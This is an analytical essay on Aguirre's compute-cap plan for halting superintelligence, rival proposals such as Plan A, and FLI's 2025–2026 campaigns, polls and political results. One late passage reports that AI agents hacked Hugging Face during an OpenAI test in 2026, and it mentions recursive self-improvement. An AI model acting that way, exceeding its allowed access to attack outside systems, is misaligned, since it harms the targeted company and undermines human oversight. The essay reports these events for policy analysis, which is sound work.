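Aguirre anticipated that better algorithms would weaken the cap. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for frontier models, a government would have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ to about 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP after three years to hold capability constant. By December 2026, 21 months after the essay, the equivalent cap would have been about 2×10²⁶ FLOP, which would have outlawed Grok 4, a product people were already using.

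Progress may well be faster than that. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 assessment, attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year and contributes the smaller share, algorithms contribute more than a further fivefold gain each year. After three years at that rate, the cap would have to be below 8×10²⁴ FLOP, which is under Aguirre's reporting threshold.

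No single yearly figure can settle this, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. This scale dependence slightly strengthens Aguirre's case, since developers working under a cap would miss the gains that appear only above it.

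Aguirre told *Clearer Thinking* that he found it hard to imagine arbitrarily powerful AI without much more compute. He also admits in the essay that compute could one day become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate capabilities or risks directly. Even then, the cap would have bought time, which is a reasonable defence of having one. But by late 2026, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was too high to hold AI anywhere near its March 2025 level.

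AI companies have begun to discuss another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this loss and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient algorithm reaches a given loss with less compute, so a limit on loss would not become outdated the way a compute cap does. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response, points out that loss does not measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches them to write code and solve science problems. An inspector also could not use a meter on a chip to check a model's loss, as one could to check compute.

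Some reporting has begun without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on how the company allocates compute. Aguirre would require every large developer to report the compute used for each model, and would not let companies choose which figures to report.

### From an American pause to an international agency

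In Aguirre's example rollout, the US government first asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. Within about a year, the government would require developers to register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and large clusters would need regular permission from a governor to keep computing.

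The United States would then negotiate an agreement with China and any other country able to make advanced chips. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would receive usage reports, at first from the companies and later directly from the chips. Members would restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries that stayed out and give technical help to those that joined. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

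A rival might refuse to join, or join and cheat. In the first stage of Aguirre's plan, the United States would warn other countries that it may end its pause if they do not follow. This protects the United States from being the only country to stop, but the threat is hard to believe if American leaders accept his argument, because they would be threatening to resume a race they thought would ruin them too.

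The United States would at least start from a strong position. *The Epoch Brief* for November reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. China could not quickly overtake the United States with bigger training runs, which gives both governments some time to detect cheating. However, some chips get past export controls. In October, *The Epoch Brief* described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026). Cheating would also take fewer chips if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

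Aguirre cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent when he spoke to *Clearer Thinking*. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and most other countries joined in return for benefits. The comparison supports his view that two powers can restrain the rest, but it is less helpful on how they would restrain themselves, because the nuclear powers kept their weapons, while the United States and China would both have to give up superintelligence.

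The other big objection is surveillance. Aguirre replies that regulators would need to know only how much computation the chips had done, without seeing users' data or the models themselves, and that outsiders could inspect the monitoring software. He concedes that this would resemble nationalising computation, but he prefers it to a government merging with the AI companies. His reply addresses privacy better than it addresses the abuse of power. A governor that can switch off an unsafe model can also switch off a political opponent's model, which is a good reason to divide the permission among several governors.

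Monitoring would also spread as hardware got cheaper. Aguirre cites a fall of about 30 per cent a year in the cost of a given level of performance. At that rate, a cluster fast enough to trigger reporting would cost about $140,000 after ten years, down from $5 million. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 defence of chip controls, accepts that if production looks likely to reach about twice its current level, governments may eventually have to limit sales of consumer chips or redesign them so that nobody can train AI on them.

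### Two rival plans

Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a more centralised proposal that would put all frontier AI development under a single international body. The proposal relies on categorical bans where his own plan uses graded restrictions, and he thinks it would take even more political will and coordination.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to compute. It describes a future, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the two governments would locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on capabilities until AI was as able as the greatest human experts, and hold it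 there for about a decade while they used that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Developers would slow their work on algorithms but keep adding compute, because governments can guard a data centre, while a rival's secret project can copy an idea. Extra compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs. Kokotajlo told reporters for Axios' *First look* that he wants companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

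*five counterintuitive insights from plan a* gives a ten-year version of Plan A a 95 per cent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50 per cent for a simple slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps and 20 per cent for no slowdown. These are the personal judgements of someone who helped write the plan. The simple slowdown is cruder than Aguirre's proposal, which adds liability and licensing and leaves room for research below the cap. The plan's author objects to the simple slowdown because a cap also limits safety research, and a long delay achieves little if researchers spend it studying models unlike the ones they will eventually have to control. This objection partly applies to Aguirre's proposal too.

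Plan A could fail badly, though. The same author cites a colleague's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a renewed race would move much faster than the one the deal had stopped. To limit that danger, Plan A has the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. Each side would struggle to defend its data centres so close to its rival, and would destroy them if the deal collapsed.

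Aguirre's plan has a milder form of the same weakness. It would cap the compute used for each model but not the number of chips in the world, and he expects the AI hardware industry to remain enormous. If his agreement broke down, developers could pool those chips for much larger training runs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement suggested restricting the supply of compute itself while letting work on algorithms continue, and guessed that in many cases this could gain 15 to 30 years.

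## How a public statement was meant to create political demand

None of these plans can begin until a government wants to adopt one. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre called political and social will the missing ingredient, and he expected it to come from either advocacy or an AI disaster. In July 2025 he told *Clearer Thinking* that his "job one" was to convince key decision-makers that nobody was about to develop a controllable superintelligence. Three months later, FLI invited the general public to sign the Statement on Superintelligence.

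### From shared opinion to political will

FLI has explained in several places how the statement would lead to a ban. Its stated aim in the preamble is to create common knowledge of opposition. Many people had asked Tegmark why FLI had not defined its terms as carefully as a law would. He answered in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that experts and legislators should settle the wording later, "once the political will has formed". Neither source explains how common knowledge becomes political will, so that step in the table is an inference.

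| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Many experts, public figures and voters already oppose a race to superintelligence | FLI's poll and list of signatories |
| The statement makes their opposition common knowledge | FLI, in the preamble |
| Politicians find it safer to act once they can see that others agree | Inferred |
| Political will forms, and legislators then write precise laws | Tegmark |
| The United States and China stop their own developers, then everyone else's | Aguirre, on *Clearer Thinking* |

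Politicians can privately agree on a policy and still do nothing. Suppose that 60 of the 100 US senators would vote for a ban, but only if each expected at least 50 colleagues to do the same. If each believes that only 20 others agree, none of them will vote for it. Telling every senator the true number in secret might not help, because each could still doubt that the others had heard it. With a public announcement, they would all learn the number and know that the others had too. Voters have a similar problem, since those who think hardly anyone else cares about superintelligence have little reason to raise it with candidates, who then have little reason to act.

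Tegmark ran into the same problem while collecting signatures. Someone at a leading AI company told him they would sign if they did not fear for their career. He invited employees to email him a conditional promise to sign if five, ten or some other number of colleagues did too. If six people at one company each set the number at five, he could publish all six names together. If only five people came forward, he would keep their names private.

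Common knowledge helps only people who hold back because they are unsure of one another, so it does not persuade officials who disagree. Shortly before the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported both remarks and disclosed that FLI funds Transformer's publisher.

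The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, had already tried to create common knowledge in 2023 with the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, and had described its purpose in almost the same words. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, but signing didn't require them to change anything they did, and their companies went on building more powerful systems.

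FLI's 2025 statement was harder for the chief executives of AI companies to sign. Tegmark wrote that it "conveniently separates" people who want to race to superintelligence safely from people who do not want to race at all, and that a key goal was to make the public aware of this split. None of the chief executives he had written to signed. This probably helped his campaign, because he could show voters which side the companies were on.

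### A short text and a broad coalition

FLI had good reason to leave out policy detail. Mowshowitz, who declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, recalls that opponents used the letter for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that pause. A thirty-word statement leaves less for opponents to attack and for allies to disagree about. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping superintelligence, would have written a different statement but supported this one.

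The statement's brevity also allowed an unusual mix of people to sign. Hardin lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's White House strategist, alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The other signatories include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, two evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. Bannon's name makes the list harder for a Republican legislator to dismiss than one made up of Democrats and AI researchers, and Rice's name does the same for Democrats. Politicians can learn more about the breadth of opposition from signatories who agree on little else than from another thousand who already campaign on AI.

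Because the statement required public buy-in before the ban could be lifted, opinion polls became evidence for keeping the ban. FLI released a poll with the statement. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Aguirre said at the launch. "We did."

The argument that the public is opposed depends on the poll, because the number of signatures is tiny next to a national electorate. The latest count is also unclear. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 signatures soon after the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 soon afterwards. A July 2026 copy of FLI's website for the *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected. FLI's list of open letters shows the figure 134,015 beside the statement, with no explanation of the difference.

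### What Americans told the pollster

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and that critics warned of "extreme risks". They might have answered differently without this briefing.

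| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Views the pollster classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Everyone else | About 4% |

The first two rows add up to the 64 per cent in FLI's publicity. The pollster reported a combined 16 per cent for the two groups that favoured development, so the 11 per cent comes from subtraction. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), FLI also reports that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12 per cent opposed strong regulation. Another 64 per cent figure, for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, comes from a separate question.

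At the launch Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. That group includes people whose answers were undecided or ambiguous, and the 11 per cent who would let companies proceed through normal business processes, which is roughly what companies were already doing. The poll supports a weaker claim, that nearly two-thirds of adults opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions.

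Even the 64 per cent figure does not quite measure support for FLI's statement, because people who chose the second option wanted confirmation of safety but did not say they also wanted a scientific consensus or a public veto.

Some of the support for regulation was also shallow. Respondents could back more than one approach, and regulating AI like ordinary software was among the three most popular. People working in AI and machine learning supported heavy regulation more than any other approach, yet 52 per cent of them also supported unrestricted development. Some respondents evidently agreed with whatever they were offered. The question in the table is more reliable because its answers are mutually exclusive.

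People who knew more about AI were more likely to oppose developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Among those who scored well on a quiz about what AI could already do, 72 per cent were opposed, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored badly. But 67 per cent of all adults expected somebody to develop it anyway. This expectation may be a bigger obstacle for FLI than disagreement, because people rarely campaign against something they think is inevitable. If they learned that most others were also opposed, they might think a campaign was worth trying.

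### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, explained that several of these states were considering AI laws. All five were also due to elect a senator that November. The script Hardin quotes is about work and family. It honours the hands that built America and says that a machine cannot "take pride in a hard day's work", but it does not mention superintelligence.

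FLI and its allies followed this in March with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which they ratified in New Orleans. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), its 33 principles include labels for bots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose companies cause certain serious harms. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies backed it. Unlike a celebrity who signs the superintelligence statement, a teachers' union has members to mobilise and long-standing contacts with politicians. To gain this kind of support, the coalition spread its attention over many more demands.

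FLI hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September to make Congress move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). Several hundred people came. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Steve Bannon wanted executive action because he thought Congress was too slow, and he also wanted to cut China off from American chips. The two men could share a platform because both wanted AI to slow down. But they disagreed about China, and Aguirre's plan cannot work unless the American and Chinese governments cooperate.

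The next day, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) included a warning from Aguirre that machines could end up running civilisation. The millions in that headline are not signatories of FLI's statement. Another petition, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, came from popular video creators working with the Center for AI Safety and called for a global slowdown through international agreements. Signatories gave a postal code so that the organisers could send each signature to that person's own representatives, which puts more direct pressure on a legislator than a worldwide total does.

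FLI also responded quickly to events. When Anthropic warned about self-improving AI in June, FLI said the world was approaching "a runaway to superintelligence". In September, world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre said that every country should license AI systems before development and release, hold companies liable and executives criminally liable, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market. The licensing and liability proposals come from his essay. He did not repeat his call for a compute cap. Of the dangerous capabilities, he singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

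Four days later, Mark Brakel, FLI's global director of policy, urged governments to invest in hardware verification so that the United States and China could one day check each other's compliance. He also warned them not to shield AI companies from liability in exchange for letting in inspectors.

### What had changed by December 2026

There is little evidence that the campaigns changed many minds. In February 2026 FLI commissioned another survey, of 1,004 likely voters, and described it in *New Poll* (2026). The declaration's website reports that 69 per cent favoured prohibiting superintelligence. That is five points above the 2025 figure, but the difference could easily come from the method, because the new poll surveyed likely voters instead of all adults and asked them to choose between opposing statements. FLI's strategy does not depend on converting people, though, because it aims to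 get politicians to act on opposition that already exists.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, bringing the statement's central demand to Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the day after the assembly. But by early December the bill had not become law, and no government had prohibited superintelligence. The 22 countries at the United Nations had signed a declaration rather than a treaty with enforceable limits.

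The November midterms brought better news for supporters of regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's political committees lost. Tomorrow Together, a committee on the other side, won all six races in which it spent money, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, said the pro-human movement was winning.

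He claimed more than the results support. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who funded them. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributed much of the anger over AI to data centres. A voter who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence, and might be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more people named corruption or the cost of living. They consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. Still, legislators have now seen candidates oppose the AI industry and win, and this common knowledge is useful because politicians watch election results more closely than petitions.

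Aguirre had also expected a disaster to create political will, and smaller incidents may already have created some. During an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations then warned that safeguards were "unravelling". World leaders discussed AI that September, and they might have done so even if FLI had never published its statement. But because of its earlier work, FLI had allies and specific demands ready.

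### Objections to the strategy

Besides worrying about research, Dean Ball objected to the missing details because he thought any workable version of the ban would be unpleasant to sign. Enforcing it, he argued, would take a global body with almost unchecked power. Mowshowitz replied that the alternative of building superintelligence as soon as anyone can would also be unpleasant to sign, and that people can oppose that without endorsing a world government. The blogger Scott Alexander defended stating a goal first and working out the policy later. Tegmark pointed out that reformers called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

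Ball answered, correctly, that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Reformers could point to children already working in factories, whereas a government would have to stop a superintelligence before it existed. Russell replied that the statement only requires adequate safety measures, but this leaves open who would check them. Tegmark and Alexander are still right about the order in which politics usually works, and a statement that settled every detail would probably have lost either Bannon's or Rice's signature. The sponsors of a bill, however, must settle the definitions that the statement put off.

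Another objection is that a ban would fail because somebody would ignore it. One of Mowshowitz's commenters expected secret military projects, or China, to continue until the results became impossible to hide. The statement doesn't address this. Aguirre proposes controlling the chips, so his case that a ban would hold depends on whether governments can do that, however popular the ban became.

Critics of AGI have long complained that talk of future machines distracts from the harms AI already causes. FLI's work in 2026 suggests that attention to present harms can also distract from superintelligence. In March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. These measures may well help families, but they do not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. Politicians can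 win the movement's approval by regulating chatbots without acting on superintelligence.

FLI may have chosen its new themes because warnings of extinction do not mobilise enough people. Another of Mowshowitz's commenters thought that twenty years of apocalyptic messages had exhausted the public, and that people would ignore new ones until a real catastrophe. But Bryson Gillette found that 66 per cent of adults considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. All six risks in the survey scored between 61 and 66 per cent, however, including the concentration of power at 65, and extinction convinced only 48 per cent of those who knew least about AI. People who agree with a reason in a survey may also be unwilling to do something harder, such as calling a senator.

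The campaign group ControlAI still puts extinction first. Its *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the group takes its case directly to lawmakers. The press coverage it lists includes a December 2025 Guardian story about scores of British parliamentarians joining a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. This approach is closer to what Aguirre called his "job one". It also creates common knowledge among lawmakers, since each parliamentarian can see which colleagues have already signed. But the call they signed was for regulation, which is much weaker than a ban.
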